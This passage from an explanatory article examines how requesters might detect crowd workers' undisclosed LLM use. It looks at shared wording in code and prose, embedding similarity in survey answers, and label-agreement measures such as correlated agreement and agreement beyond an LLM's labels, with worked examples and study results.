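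Researchers who measure human performance on coding tests tend to watch people work or use answers that predate LLMs. For example, METR's reviewers check recordings of the HCAST attempts. These attempts could also provide the missing trial if METR kept the code from those it removed for prohibited AI use. JPlag could score the removed and accepted programs against reference answers, and the reviewers' decisions could be used to label who had used an LLM. However, there may be too few removed attempts for a precise result, and many of the tasks involve more than writing one program.

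Direct observation also reveals LLM use that would leave almost nothing for a detector to compare. *ChatGPT* (2026) describes an experiment in which ten people changed unfamiliar code while thinking aloud, and five were not allowed any AI tools. One of those five twice opened an AI summary in web search results by mistake. The researchers kept this person in the study because the participant had only glanced at the summaries and seemed to find them unhelpful.

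## Written answers: shared wording in prose

JPlag can ignore the names in a program because they are arbitrary labels, but the words of a prose answer carry its content, so replacing one word with a synonym ends a match. A detector could avoid this by replacing each word with its part of speech, but it would then match many unrelated sentences with the same structure as "the doctor treated the patient".

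### Runs of words and gaps

Suppose four workers each summarise the same medical study in one sentence:

- A: The study found that the vaccine does not raise the risk of autism in young children.
- B: The study showed that the vaccine does not increase the risk of autism in small children.
- C: In young children, the vaccine does not raise the risk of autism, the study found.
- D: Vaccinated toddlers were no likelier to become autistic, according to the researchers.

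Summaries A and B have 16 words each and share 13. The other three are synonyms, which split the shared words into runs of two, five, five and one. With a minimum match length of nine, JPlag's standard for code, all four runs are too short and the pair scores 0 percent.

Another measure, the longest common subsequence, is the longest list of words that appears in both texts in the same order, however many other words come in between. For A and B, the list contains all 13 shared words, so JPlag's formula gives 2 × 13 / (16 + 16), or 81 percent.

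| Compared with A | Runs of at least 9 words | Runs of at least 3 words | Longest common subsequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: three synonyms | 0% | 63% | 81% |
| C: two phrases moved | 58% | 97% | 58% |
| D: new wording | 0% | 0% | 7% |

Summary C shows a weakness of the longest common subsequence. JPlag can match blocks in any order, so with a minimum match length of three words it finds all 15 words of C in A. The longest common subsequence must keep words in the same order, so it misses the two phrases that moved. Neither method finds anything useful in D, which makes the same point in different words.

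MOSS ignores spaces and compares characters, so for A and B it could match runs of 22 and 19 characters. Whether it would report them depends on settings that users cannot change.

Allowing gaps also raises the scores of unrelated texts. Any two English paragraphs contain "the", "of" and "in" several times, and some of these will line up. A score of 25 percent on this measure may therefore mean very little.

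### The Prolific experiment

In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) applied this measure to real crowd work. They used the same kind of task as the group's earlier Mechanical Turk study, but recruited workers on Prolific. Each worker had to summarise one of 16 medical abstracts in at least 100 words.

The first of two studies, on 3 July 2023, gave 168 workers no instructions about LLMs. The researchers again trained their own classifier, this time with summaries by GPT-4 as well as ChatGPT. They estimated LLM use at 33 to 35 percent, depending on how they converted the classifier's probabilities into a count. The estimate from GPTZero, the commercial detector, was 28.5 percent. The researchers' classifier had no information about copying and pasting, yet it labelled 55 percent of summaries synthetic when the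 worker had copied text, compared with 9 percent when the worker had not.

Three weeks later, the researchers randomly assigned 720 other workers to nine conditions, each pairing one of three versions of the instructions with one of three levels of difficulty in getting the text into an LLM. The table shows the classifier's estimate of LLM use in each condition.

| Instructions | No hurdle | Abstract shown as an image | Copy-and-paste disabled |
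|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about LLMs | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Summarise "in your own words" | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Do not use ChatGPT or other AI | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

An explicit ban combined with either hurdle cut LLM use by a little over 40 percent. Asking people to use their own words had no significant effect. With about 80 people per condition, each estimate could be off by four to seven percentage points, so small differences between neighbouring cells mean little.

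The workers themselves reported less use, with 16 percent saying they had used an LLM in the condition with no ban and no hurdle. The researchers also counted workers who were very unlikely to have been flagged by mistake, because they had either finished faster than anyone could read and type or pasted text ending in the blank lines that ChatGPT's website added. This method gave 11 percent in the same condition. It identified 31 people across the experiment, and only 11 of them admitted using an LLM, even though the researchers had promised that the answer would not affect their pay.

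Preventing LLM use made the summaries less informative. The researchers had marked the words in each abstract that carried essential information about the participants, the treatment and the outcome. Summaries labeled synthetic kept 40 percent of these words, and summaries labeled human kept 31 percent. Among the summaries labeled human, an explicit ban on AI lowered the percentage further.

To measure how alike the summaries were, the researchers grouped the summaries of each abstract by whether the classifier labelled them synthetic or human. They computed a score based on the longest common subsequence for every pair within a group. The scores averaged 45.6 percent for summaries labelled synthetic and 27.1 percent for those labelled human.

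The gap is large, but the classifier may have created part of it. It labels a summary synthetic if the text resembles the ChatGPT and GPT-4 output it was trained on, and texts that resemble the same output are likely to resemble one another. Workers who asked an LLM for an unusual style, or heavily edited what it wrote, would tend to be classified as human. Grouping workers by whether they admitted using an LLM would avoid this problem, but the two published averages rely on the classifier.

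The 45.6 percent figure also does not correspond to any score from MOSS or JPlag. Summaries A and B above score 81 percent by longest common subsequence but can still score zero in JPlag, so a typical pair of synthetic summaries might share no matching run long enough for JPlag to count. Nobody appears to have tried either tool on these summaries, although the researchers have published them.

A difference between averages also does not show which worker used an LLM. The experiment produced about 45 summaries of each abstract, and the classifier's estimates suggest that about ten were synthetic. That gives 45 pairs of synthetic summaries and 595 pairs of human ones. If the human pairs' scores are normally distributed around 27.1 percent with a standard deviation of 10 points, about 19 of those pairs (3 percent) would score above 45.6 percent, as would about 22 of the synthetic pairs. Nearly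 half of the pairs above that line would come from people who wrote their own summaries, even before counting pairs of one human and one synthetic summary.

### When everyone has the same source text

People who summarise an abstract often copy from it. In the first Prolific study, Veselovsky and colleagues measured how much of each summary came from the abstract when the worker had used copy-and-paste. The share was under 20 percent in 91 percent of the synthetic summaries and 71 percent of the human ones. It never exceeded 40 percent in a synthetic summary, but was more than half in five human summaries.

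The published percentages imply that this comparison included about 40 human and 49 synthetic summaries, of which roughly 12 human and 4 synthetic ones overlapped with the abstract by 20 percent or more. A requester who treated such overlap as a sign of LLM use would be wrong about three times in four. The classifier may exaggerate the difference, since it should classify sentences that doctors wrote for a medical journal as human. But it makes sense that human summaries overlap more, because copying a sentence is the quickest way for a person to summarise it, whereas an LLM can rephrase it just as easily.

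Wording copied from the source also affects comparisons between workers. One of the abstracts ends with the sentence "This study provides strong evidence against the hypothesis that MMR vaccination causes autism." If two people working without an LLM each paste it into a 100-word summary, they share a run of 13 words, and JPlag gives them a score of at least 13 percent. Two LLM users whose summaries paraphrase the sentence differently might score zero. The first pair would then rank higher, although neither person had seen the other's answer.

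A requester using MOSS or JPlag can exclude wording shared with the abstract by submitting the abstract in the same way as supplied code. Before applying a measure that allows gaps, the requester can delete from each answer every run of, say, five or more words that it shares with the abstract.

Neither step removes everything that comes from the source. Any correct summary of the vaccine study will mention Denmark, autism and perhaps the 537,303 children in it, and these words will still match between answers. A summary made mostly of pasted sentences will have little text left to compare. LLM-written summaries also reuse some of the abstract's phrases, so their scores will fall too. A requester therefore has to treat the human answers used as a baseline in the same way.

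Survey questions can cause the same problem. Stafford, Preston and Pike (2024), in *Participant Use of Artificial Intelligence in Online Focus Groups*, suspected some participants in their video sessions of pasting ChatGPT's answers into the chat box. Several of the suspicious answers began by rephrasing the question. One participant, asked about having "eaten to the point where you could not eat anymore", replied with almost the same words in the first person. Many people who write their own answers also begin this way, so a requester should remove the question's wording from answers before comparing them.

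### Similar ideas in different words

Bruce Maxwell, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, noticed similar wording while grading exams for an online course in 2024. Maxwell told The Hechinger Report that essays had the same phrases and "the same commas", although the students lived around the country and had probably not worked together. The paragraphs were very similar but not identical.

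Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on a large scale in *Artificial Hivemind*, collecting 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests from each of more than 70 LLMs. They used an embedding model to compare the answers. Like Gacek's system for code, it turns each text into a vector and gives pairs with similar meanings a score close to 1. Within a single LLM, the average similarity between answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Between different LLMs, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

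If these figures carry over to crowd work, a pool of prose answers from several LLMs may be nearly as uniform in content as a pool from a single LLM. Programs by different LLMs, however, were clearly less alike than programs by the same LLM, although that comparison used a different scale.

The written answers shared little wording. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a product description for phone cases, in which DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the five-word phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". The other two shared phrases they list for this pair have three words each. In another example, two versions of Alibaba's Qwen returned the same nine-word motto. If JPlag's minimum match length were set to nine words, only the motto would count.

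The 0.8 figure also needs a better comparison than the paper provides. Jiang and colleagues compared it with pairs of answers to different requests, which scored between 0.1 and 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that any two sensible answers to the same question would score higher than that. From the original answers of 43 of the LLMs, they picked pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of them exceeded 0.8.

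Some homogeneity remains after this correction. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* exceeded 0.8 about two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer LLMs for a metaphor about time, 80.5 percent of the 750 answers mentioned a river. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither paper measured how often they still do. A worker who writes that time is a river may therefore have used an LLM or simply chosen the most obvious metaphor.

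Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers from crowd workers in a small pilot, but they suspected that LLMs had written most of the submissions and did not use them as a baseline. A requester who wants a human baseline for prose faces the same problem, and buying more answers on the same platform may only add more LLM-written text.

Shared wording is stronger evidence than shared meaning. Two people can easily have the same idea, so a match in meaning is common and proves little. But people working alone will seldom write the same 15 words in a row unless they took them from the task, a stock phrase or a common source. A token comparison looks only for shared wording. A match gives the requester something concrete to investigate, but most pairs of LLM-written answers will probably not contain one.

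### What survey answers have in common

Xu and Malkin asked survey respondents how drone operators should handle people's data, then measured how similar the answers were among suspected LLM users and among everyone else. Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct words two answers share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. It averaged 0.125 among suspected LLM users and 0.099 among the others. Similarity based on embeddings averaged 0.535 and 0.347, respectively.

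The difference in wording is tiny in practice. Two answers with 25 different words each have a Jaccard similarity of about 0.125 if they share five or six words, and some of those will be words like "the" and "data". The difference in meaning is larger, at least on these scales. Suspected LLM users typically mentioned four themes, while others mentioned one, so any two suspected users' answers had more chances to overlap.

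The platform may explain much of this. Of the 46 suspected LLM users, 41 came from Mechanical Turk, compared with 8 of the other 153 participants, so comparing the two groups is nearly the same as comparing Mechanical Turk with Prolific. Some Mechanical Turk participants may also have been acting together, as their internet addresses suggest, and that could make their answers alike.

Zhang, Katoh and Pei (2025), in *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys*, obtained 20 reference answers to each survey question from four OpenAI models. They then recorded the highest embedding similarity between each participant's answer and any of the reference answers. They used three surveys from 2021, which ChatGPT could not have affected, and three from 2023 and 2024.

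| Similarity to the closest reference | Answers from 2021 | Answers from 2023–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.7 | 11.0% | 9.7% |
| Above 0.8 | 1.6% | 5.5% |
| Above 0.9 | 0.2% | 2.1% |

At 0.7, the method flagged older answers slightly more often than newer ones, so a match at that level is not evidence of LLM use. At 0.9, it flagged one of 643 older answers and 40 of 1,884 newer ones. The difference is encouraging, but one false positive is too few to estimate a false-positive rate, and the surveys covered different topics and recruited from different places. The number of LLM-written answers that scored below 0.9 is unknown.

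This group asked GPT-3.5-Turbo whether each survey answer was AI-generated, and from the results estimated that LLMs wrote about 30 percent of recent answers. Xu and Malkin mistakenly attribute that estimate to text similarity. GPT-3.5-Turbo also flagged an average of 6 percent of answers in the surveys from 2021. The similarity method gave far lower estimates at any threshold that left most of the older answers unflagged.

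In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a participant's answer about cyberbullying by AI had a similarity of 0.95 to a reference answer, but the two shared little wording. Both argue that AI can target individuals and that bullying by AI deserves the same response as bullying by humans. Their longest shared run is eight words, "measures must be taken to prevent and address". A comparison that counts only shared runs of at least nine words gives the pair a score of zero. With a minimum of eight, the score is only 14 percent, because the run accounts for 16 of the 113 words in the two answers combined.

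LLM-written stories can share a template in the same way. *An Investigation on How AI-Generated Responses Affect Software Engineering Surveys* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2025) examined 49 suspicious answers from two surveys on Prolific. Asked how they had used an LLM at work, 17 participants described a task, the request they made, the code they got back and the time they saved or the lesson they learned, though the tasks differed. Two answers in another group opened with a shared run that was also eight words long, "At work, I was tasked with optimizing a", and then one continued with a Python script and the other with a data pipeline.

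The researchers had picked these answers partly because they looked alike, so their similarity cannot also confirm that LLMs wrote them. A commercial classifier rated 38 of the 49 as entirely AI-generated and 7 as not AI-generated at all. People in similar circumstances can also write similar answers. In the second survey, which specifically recruited low-income students in developing countries, three participants told similar stories about growing up poor and struggling with bad internet access.

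Comparing characters can miss text copied exactly from an LLM if the worker pasted only part of its answer. Stafford and colleagues used Levenshtein similarity, which is based on how many characters someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. They compared the typed answers of 42 participants with one ChatGPT answer per question and flagged nine people whose average similarity was at least 10 percent. The highest score among the nine was 17 percent.

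Such a low score is hard to interpret. If ChatGPT's answer has 2,000 characters and someone pastes 300 of them unchanged, the other 1,700 count as differences and the similarity is only 15 percent. Two texts can also score 15 percent merely because they share an alphabet and common words. The 10 percent threshold came from a medical journal's rule for spotting redundant publications, not from answers people wrote alone, so the number of false positives is unknown. A search for shared runs of text would suit this case better because it would find the 300 characters wherever they occurred.

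Very short answers can reveal a shared idea but contain too few words for a similarity detector to match. Xu and Malkin asked participants whom they would like to have dinner with. Sixteen of the 46 suspected LLM users named a scientist, compared with one of the other 153 participants. Six of the sixteen chose Alan Turing. With a minimum match length of nine words, JPlag could not match two answers of "Alan Turing", but a requester could find them by counting identical answers.

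## Labels and ratings: agreement in place of shared text

Someone who marks a comment as toxic, or picks the better of two responses, submits one choice from a short list, which gives MOSS or JPlag only a single token to compare. Counting identical answers doesn't help detect LLM use either, because when five people answer a yes-or-no question, at least three must give the same answer.

A requester could join each worker's labels on the same 50 items into a list and compare the lists. But if two careful workers agree on 80 percent of items, and the agreements are independent, any given nine consecutive labels match with probability 0.8⁹, or 13 percent. More often than not, the two lists would share a run of nine, which is long enough for JPlag to count. JPlag also ignores where a run occurs, so nine "not toxic" labels in a row would match nine in a row anywhere in the other list.

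The nearest equivalent of a similarity score is agreement, the share of items on which two workers chose the same label. Researchers who study exam cheating also measure agreement. *The Detection of Cheating on E-Exams in Higher Education* describes one such statistic, the share of an examinee's answers that are identical to those of the examinee who answered most similarly.

If the requester knows the right answers, shared mistakes may be stronger evidence of LLM use than shared correct answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 LLMs on multiple-choice questions. Those that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average, so two LLM users would often make the same mistakes. But people may also choose the wrong options that LLMs choose, and many labels and ratings have no right answer.

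### Agreement as a sign of quality

Requesters usually want high agreement. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) explains that if several people give the same labels, they probably understood the instructions in the same way, so the labels are more trustworthy. Low agreement can mean that the instructions are unclear, the items allow several readings, or some workers are careless.

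A common measure of agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It is 1 if annotators always agree and 0 if they agree only as much as expected by chance.

He and colleagues tested whether alpha changes when an LLM replaces a member of a group. They substituted GPT-4o mini for one person at a time, first among 19 people who had rated films and then among 43 crowd workers who had judged the truth of politicians' statements about COVID-19. For the films, alpha was 0.199 with or without the LLM. For the statements, it went from 0.098 to 0.100.

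This is partly because the groups are large, so one member has little effect on alpha. Even replacing one person's labels with random ones lowered alpha only to 0.164 for the films and 0.090 for the statements. A requester who monitors alpha would therefore probably miss a single LLM user. If many workers used the same LLM, alpha could rise and make the data look better.

GPT-4o mini rated the statements differently from people. It tended to avoid "true" and "false" and choose the middle of the scale, but a cautious person might do the same.

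### Paying for answers nobody can check

Peer prediction is a family of methods for rewarding honest answers when nobody knows the correct ones. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed it in 2005. Each person's reward depends on how well their answer predicts that of a randomly chosen peer. As *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) explains, if everyone starts with the same beliefs, honesty is an equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by answering dishonestly while the others are honest. But other equilibria exist, and people who all give an uninformative answer can earn at least as much.

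The original method also required the requester to know in advance how people's answers are related. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) describes later methods that avoid this requirement by having each person answer many items. One is correlated agreement, which Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*. It rewards two workers when their answers to the same item agree and penalises them when their answers to different items agree.

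The penalty removes the benefit of always giving the popular answer. Suppose 5 percent of comments are toxic and a worker labels everything "not toxic" without reading it. This worker agrees with a perfect colleague on 95 percent of comments. The worker's label for one comment also matches the colleague's label for a different comment 95 percent of the time, so the score is 0.95 − 0.95, or 0. Two perfect workers agree on every comment, and their labels for different comments match 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5 percent, of the time, so they score 1 − 0.905, or 0.095.

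Shnayder and colleagues proved that no strategy earns more in equilibrium than honest answering, and that honest answering earns strictly more than any strategy for answering without looking at the items. Workers who paste each comment into an LLM skip the effort of judging it, but their labels still depend on the comment. They therefore agree for a reason other than chance, and correlated agreement rewards them.

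### Removing the agreement that an LLM explains

*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) adapts correlated agreement to this problem. (This is not the Zhang who compared survey answers with reference answers.) The requester labels the items with an LLM, much as one would obtain reference answers for text or code. The method then measures how far two workers agree beyond what these labels explain.

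It scores each worker as follows:

1. Take an item the worker answered and pick a random peer who also answered it. Add 1 if their labels agree.
2. Pick a random item that the peer answered and that has the same LLM label. Subtract 1 if the peer's label there agrees with the worker's label on the first item.
3. Repeat for all the worker's items and average the results separately for each LLM label. Then combine the averages, weighting each by how common that LLM label is.

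With two possible labels, the expected score is

score = Σ P(Z = z) × [P(agree on the same item | Z = z) − P(agree on different items | Z = z)]

The sum runs over the possible LLM labels z, and the vertical bar means "given that". Two copyists, workers who always submit the LLM's label, both answer 1 on every item where Z = 1. They agree on 100 percent of these items, but their answers would also match 100 percent of the time if each came from a different item in this group, so their score is 0.

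Two careful workers label the same items. They both answer 1 on 60 percent and both answer 0 on 20 percent, so they agree on 80 percent. On 10 percent only the first answers 1, and on the other 10 percent only the second does. Each answers 1 on 70 percent of the items, so one worker's answer to an item would match the other's answer to a different item with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 58 percent. Their score is the difference, 0.80 − 0.58 = 0.22.

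To compare this with the older methods, suppose Z is 0 on half of all items and the careful workers' answers on that half are the mirror image of those above.

| Pair of workers | Plain agreement | Correlated agreement | Agreement beyond Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copyists | 100% | 0.50 | 0 |
| Two careful workers | 80% | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| One of each | 70% | 0.20 | 0 |

Plain agreement and correlated agreement both give the copyists the highest score. Only the last column puts the careful workers first.

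For scales with more than two labels, the method first estimates from the data which pairs of labels occur together more often than chance, given Z, and then counts those pairs as agreement. On a preference scale, "A is clearly better" and "A is slightly better" might count as agreeing.

### The assumptions behind the method

The example assumes that copyists' labels are identical to Z. But an LLM can answer differently each time, so Zhang and colleagues had to state how well Z must represent the copyists' labels.

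Their strongest guarantee covers any way of using an LLM, under two assumptions. First, once Z is known, a copyist's label gives no further information about the true answer. Second, once Z and the true answer are known, one copyist's label gives no further information about another's.

The proof treats the LLM's label as noise, so if both assumptions hold exactly, a worker who lets the LLM influence an answer only adds randomness to it. The method already counts the pairs of labels that careful workers produce together more often than chance, and no others, so adding noise cannot raise the expected score.

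If the assumptions hold only approximately, the guarantee includes an allowance for error, which grows quickly with the number of labels. With two labels and deviations of only 0.01 from each assumption, the allowance is 0.28. On the same scale, Zhang and colleagues measured only about 0.17 for pairs of real workers labelling hateful comments, with GPT-4 supplying Z. Because the allowance exceeds the measured value, the guarantee would not be useful there, even if the method still worked.

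A second guarantee covers only simple cheating, in which a worker answers some items honestly and gives copied or random labels on the rest. Because copying or scrambling labels cannot add information about a peer's labels, the highest possible score comes from one of three pairings: two careful workers, two copyists, or one of each. The guarantee holds as long as, among these pairings, two careful workers' labels have the most in common beyond Z.

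Zhang and colleagues tested these assumptions by running each of five LLMs three times on the same items. They used one run as Z and the others as copyists' labels. Both of the stronger assumptions failed, even when all three runs came from the same LLM.

Items on which the LLM is undecided are a likely reason. Suppose they make up a tenth of the items where Z = 1, and the LLM answers 0 on them half the time and always answers 1 on the rest. Two copyists then agree on 95 percent of the items where Z = 1, compared with 90.5 percent by chance, and score 0.045 instead of 0. The extra agreement arises because their 0 answers fall within the same small set of difficult items, which Z does not identify.

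The weaker assumption held in almost every test in which the requester used the same LLM as the copyist being scored. The exception was GPT-4 on preference ratings. Beyond what a third GPT-4 run explained, two GPT-4 runs had slightly more in common than two people, at 0.256 and 0.225. (These figures include disagreements as well as agreements, which makes them twice as large as the scores in the example above. The two careful workers there would get 0.44.)

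This exception matters most if copyists are common. When they are rare, a copyist's random peer is usually an honest worker, with whom they share less beyond Z. If most workers use GPT-4, copyists are mostly compared with one another and could outscore the few careful workers. This could happen on Mechanical Turk, where Xu and Malkin suspected most of their participants.

### Tests with simulated cheaters

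Zhang and colleagues tested the method on two datasets. In the first, workers on Mechanical Turk had labelled 3,459 social media comments as hateful, offensive or toxic. Five people labelled each comment, and each person labelled 73 comments on average. In the second, people recruited through Prolific had compared 10,461 pairs of LLM responses on a five-point scale. Two ordinary labellers and two experts rated each pair.

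No one had recorded who cheated, so the researchers replaced some of the people with simulated cheaters. Up to 20 percent of the pool submitted LLM labels, up to another 20 percent gave random labels, and up to another 20 percent gave the most common label on nine items in ten and guessed on the rest. The requester's Z came from a separate run of the same LLM that produced the cheaters' LLM labels.

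They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen real worker scores higher than a randomly chosen cheater. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The table shows the averages when the copyists used GPT-4.

| Labels | Plain agreement | Correlated agreement | Estimated error rates | Agreement beyond Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
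| Offensive | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Toxic | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Preference | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.85 |

The method in the fourth column, which dates from 1979, alternates between estimating the true labels and estimating each worker's error rate.

The new method did best on all four tasks, but it barely beat ordinary correlated agreement on the first three. Most of the improvement over plain agreement on those three comes from subtracting chance agreement, which a requester can do without running an LLM. Using Z made a large difference on preference ratings and also protected against unfavourable mixtures of cheaters. In the worst tenth of simulations on preference ratings, correlated agreement had an AUC of 0.43 or below, which is worse than chance. The corresponding figure for the new method was 0.77.

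When copyists used weaker LLMs, the 1979 method was often better on preference ratings. With GPT-3.5, for example, its AUC was 0.96, compared with 0.91 for the new method. Labels from a poor LLM disagree with everyone else's, so they are easy to identify as outliers. The new method was most useful against GPT-4, the strongest LLM tested.

Each AUC combines all three kinds of cheater, so these results do not show how well the method finds LLM users in particular. Some of the real workers may have used an LLM themselves, which would make the method look worse than it is. The simulated copyists were also unusually simple, since they accepted the LLM's label on every item. Nobody appears to have published a test on workers who actually used an LLM.

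The requester does not need LLM labels for the whole dataset. When 15 percent of workers were copyists, LLM labels for half the items were enough to beat correlated agreement in every case except hateful comments with GPT-3.5 copyists, and sometimes labels for 20 percent were enough.

### Choosing the LLM for comparison

In these detection tests, the requester always had labels from the LLM that the copyists used, but a real requester has to guess which LLM that is. When Zhang and colleagues took the requester's LLM labels (Z) from a different LLM, a copyist's labels often still had much more in common with people's labels than random answers would.

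Labels from the wrong LLM may still help, because LLMs tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that the errors of nine LLM judges were so correlated that the panel was worth only about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5 percent of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more strongly correlated between accurate LLMs and between LLMs from the same developer. If this pattern holds as LLMs improve, the choice of LLM may matter less. But the correlations are far from perfect. They averaged 0.39 between pairs of the nine judges, where 1 means that both judges err on exactly the same items.

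The requester can also calculate a worker's score with each of several LLMs and keep the lowest. A careful worker should score reasonably well with all of them, while a copyist should score badly with at least one. Zhang and colleagues tested this with copyists who chose at random between two LLMs, both of which the requester had, and found that taking the lowest score was more robust than the alternatives.

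A simpler approach is to measure how often each worker agrees with Z. In the example above, careful workers match the LLM's label on 70 percent of items and copyists on 100 percent, so a few dozen items would usually be enough to tell them apart. Zhang and colleagues did not include this method in their comparison on labels, but they tried something similar on peer reviews of scientific papers. They used GPT-4 to turn each review into 19 scores, such as how novel the reviewer found the paper, and penalised reviewers whose scores resembled those of an LLM-written review. The results depended heavily on how many reviewers cheated in other ways, because a reviewer who invents scores at random does not resemble an LLM either.

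That is a weakness if the aim is to find all bad workers. For a requester who cares only about LLM use, direct comparison with Z may be enough if careful people disagree with the LLM fairly often on the task.

### Workers who combine their own view with an LLM's

A worker who copies only some labels gets an intermediate score. In the example, someone who answers half the items carefully and copies the rest scores 0.11 against a careful colleague, half the 0.22 that two careful workers get. An honest worker who finds the task difficult could score the same.

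Someone who looks at every item and also consults an LLM can be even harder to identify. Zhang and colleagues constructed a case in which doing both raises the score. Suppose two workers, answering honestly, would both answer 0 on 20 percent of items and both answer 1 on 70 percent. On the remaining 10 percent, the first would answer 1 and the second 0. They would agree on 90 percent of items, compared with 62 percent by chance, and score 0.28.

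Now suppose each worker consults an LLM and answers 0 only if both they and the LLM favour 0. If the LLM favours 1 wherever the workers differ, and 0 wherever they both favour 0, the workers will agree on every item. Chance agreement rises only to 68 percent, so their score is 0.32. The case is contrived, because the LLM has to settle their disagreements in exactly the right way and Z must not reveal that it did. But it shows why the method cannot guarantee that every kind of LLM use lowers a score.

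Zhang and colleagues consider such strategies complex and impractical. A deliberate rule like this one may well be rare, but an LLM can easily influence people who aren't following any rule. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 annotators worked on subjective tasks, and some of the annotators saw labels suggested by an LLM. The suggestions made people more confident but not faster, and the distribution of labels moved towards the LLM's.

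In the same study, the researchers used the assisted labels to measure an LLM's own accuracy. On some labels, its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was up to 0.56 higher than when they used labels from unaided people. A requester who collects labels to test an LLM could therefore greatly overestimate the model's accuracy, even if every worker read every item.

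### LLM labels that match people's

Newer LLMs often agree with people about as well as people agree with one another. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) labelled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies and gave the same instructions to 13 LLMs, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. On the seven tasks where the three researchers agreed most, their average agreement (alpha) was 0.61. All the LLMs except the oldest had an alpha between 0.47 and 0.64 with the researchers. On the other seven tasks, the researchers' alpha was 0.28, and the same LLMs had an alpha of 0.29 to 0.44 with them.

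The researchers did not train together or discuss difficult cases, so an experienced team would probably have agreed more. But *Who Annotates in NLP?* reported a similar result. People who extracted details from research papers agreed with each other 79.2 percent of the time, and the best LLM agreed with people 79.9 percent.

Nakamura and colleagues also recruited 165 crowd workers, who labelled 20 texts each with copy-and-paste disabled. The workers agreed with the researchers less than the LLMs did. A crowd worker whose labels match the experts' unusually well may therefore be either excellent or using an LLM. The texts on which workers disagree are not much help in telling the two apart, because the texts that divided the researchers also divided the LLMs.

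An LLM's answer can be closer to a group's average opinion than one member's answer is. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked LLMs what percentage of a group, such as women, would find a comment toxic. One LLM estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's labels. Arithmetic partly explains this. If 70 percent of people find a comment toxic, two random people agree 58 percent of the time, but someone who always gives the majority answer agrees with a random person 70 percent of the time. A plain agreement score would therefore favour an annotator who copies answers from an LLM that has learned to predict the majority.

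Even so, agreement beyond Z may still work. Before Zhang and colleagues accounted for Z, GPT-4's preference ratings were more closely related to people's ratings than two experts' ratings were to each other. Afterward, people's ratings had more in common with each other than with GPT-4's. For newer LLMs, someone would have to check whether two people's labels still have something in common that the LLM's labels don't explain. Nakamura and colleagues' data could help, since they include three people's labels for the same texts and repeated runs of individual LLMs.

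The method would fail if an LLM were always right and people made independent mistakes. If each careful worker is right 90 percent of the time, two such workers agree on 82 percent of items where Z = 1 (0.9² + 0.1²). That is exactly the rate expected by chance, so they score 0, the same as copyists. If people share a misconception, the method would reward their shared mistakes. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend it for subjective questions and for tasks where human experts are still the standard.

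Some subjective tasks have the opposite problem of too little agreement. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) studied how people and LLMs label evaluative language using a specialised linguistic theory. Agreement was too low to rely on either, though the human annotators were not native speakers of English and the guidelines left some points unclear. If careful people hardly agree, there is little agreement beyond Z to distinguish them from copyists.

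More accurate LLMs also make it harder to pay people for effort. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) considers workers who check labels suggested by an AI system. If the system errs on one item in 100 and checking an item takes a worker effort worth 5 cents, finding each error takes 5 dollars' worth of effort on average. A bonus for accuracy has to cover that effort, so it grows without limit as errors become rarer. The paper proposes adding sentinel tasks, which reward effort regardless of how often the system errs. In a labelling job, these could be items on which the requester knows that popular LLMs give an answer careful people would reject.

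## From a flag to a finding

A requester can flag a worker for a high similarity score, a long run of shared wording, or labels that match an LLM's too closely. The value of that flag depends on how often the method errs and how many workers used an LLM.

### Flags at different prevalences

Suppose a method flags 60 percent of the workers who used an LLM (its detection rate) and 2 percent of those who did not (its false positive rate). These rates are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for MOSS or JPlag on crowd work. If 30 percent of 1,000 workers used an LLM, the method flags 180 of the 300 users and 14 of the other 700, so 93 percent of its flags are right. If only 3 percent used one, it flags 18 of the 30 users and about 19 of the other 970, so slightly more than half of its flags are wrong.

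| Prevalence | LLM users flagged | Other workers flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 18 | 19 | 48% |
| 8% | 48 | 18 | 72% |
| 30% | 180 | 14 | 93% |
| 84% | 504 | 3 | 99% |

The rows for 8 and 84 percent use the shares that Xu and Malkin flagged on Prolific and Mechanical Turk. The same method would be nearly useless as proof in some jobs and hardly needed in others.

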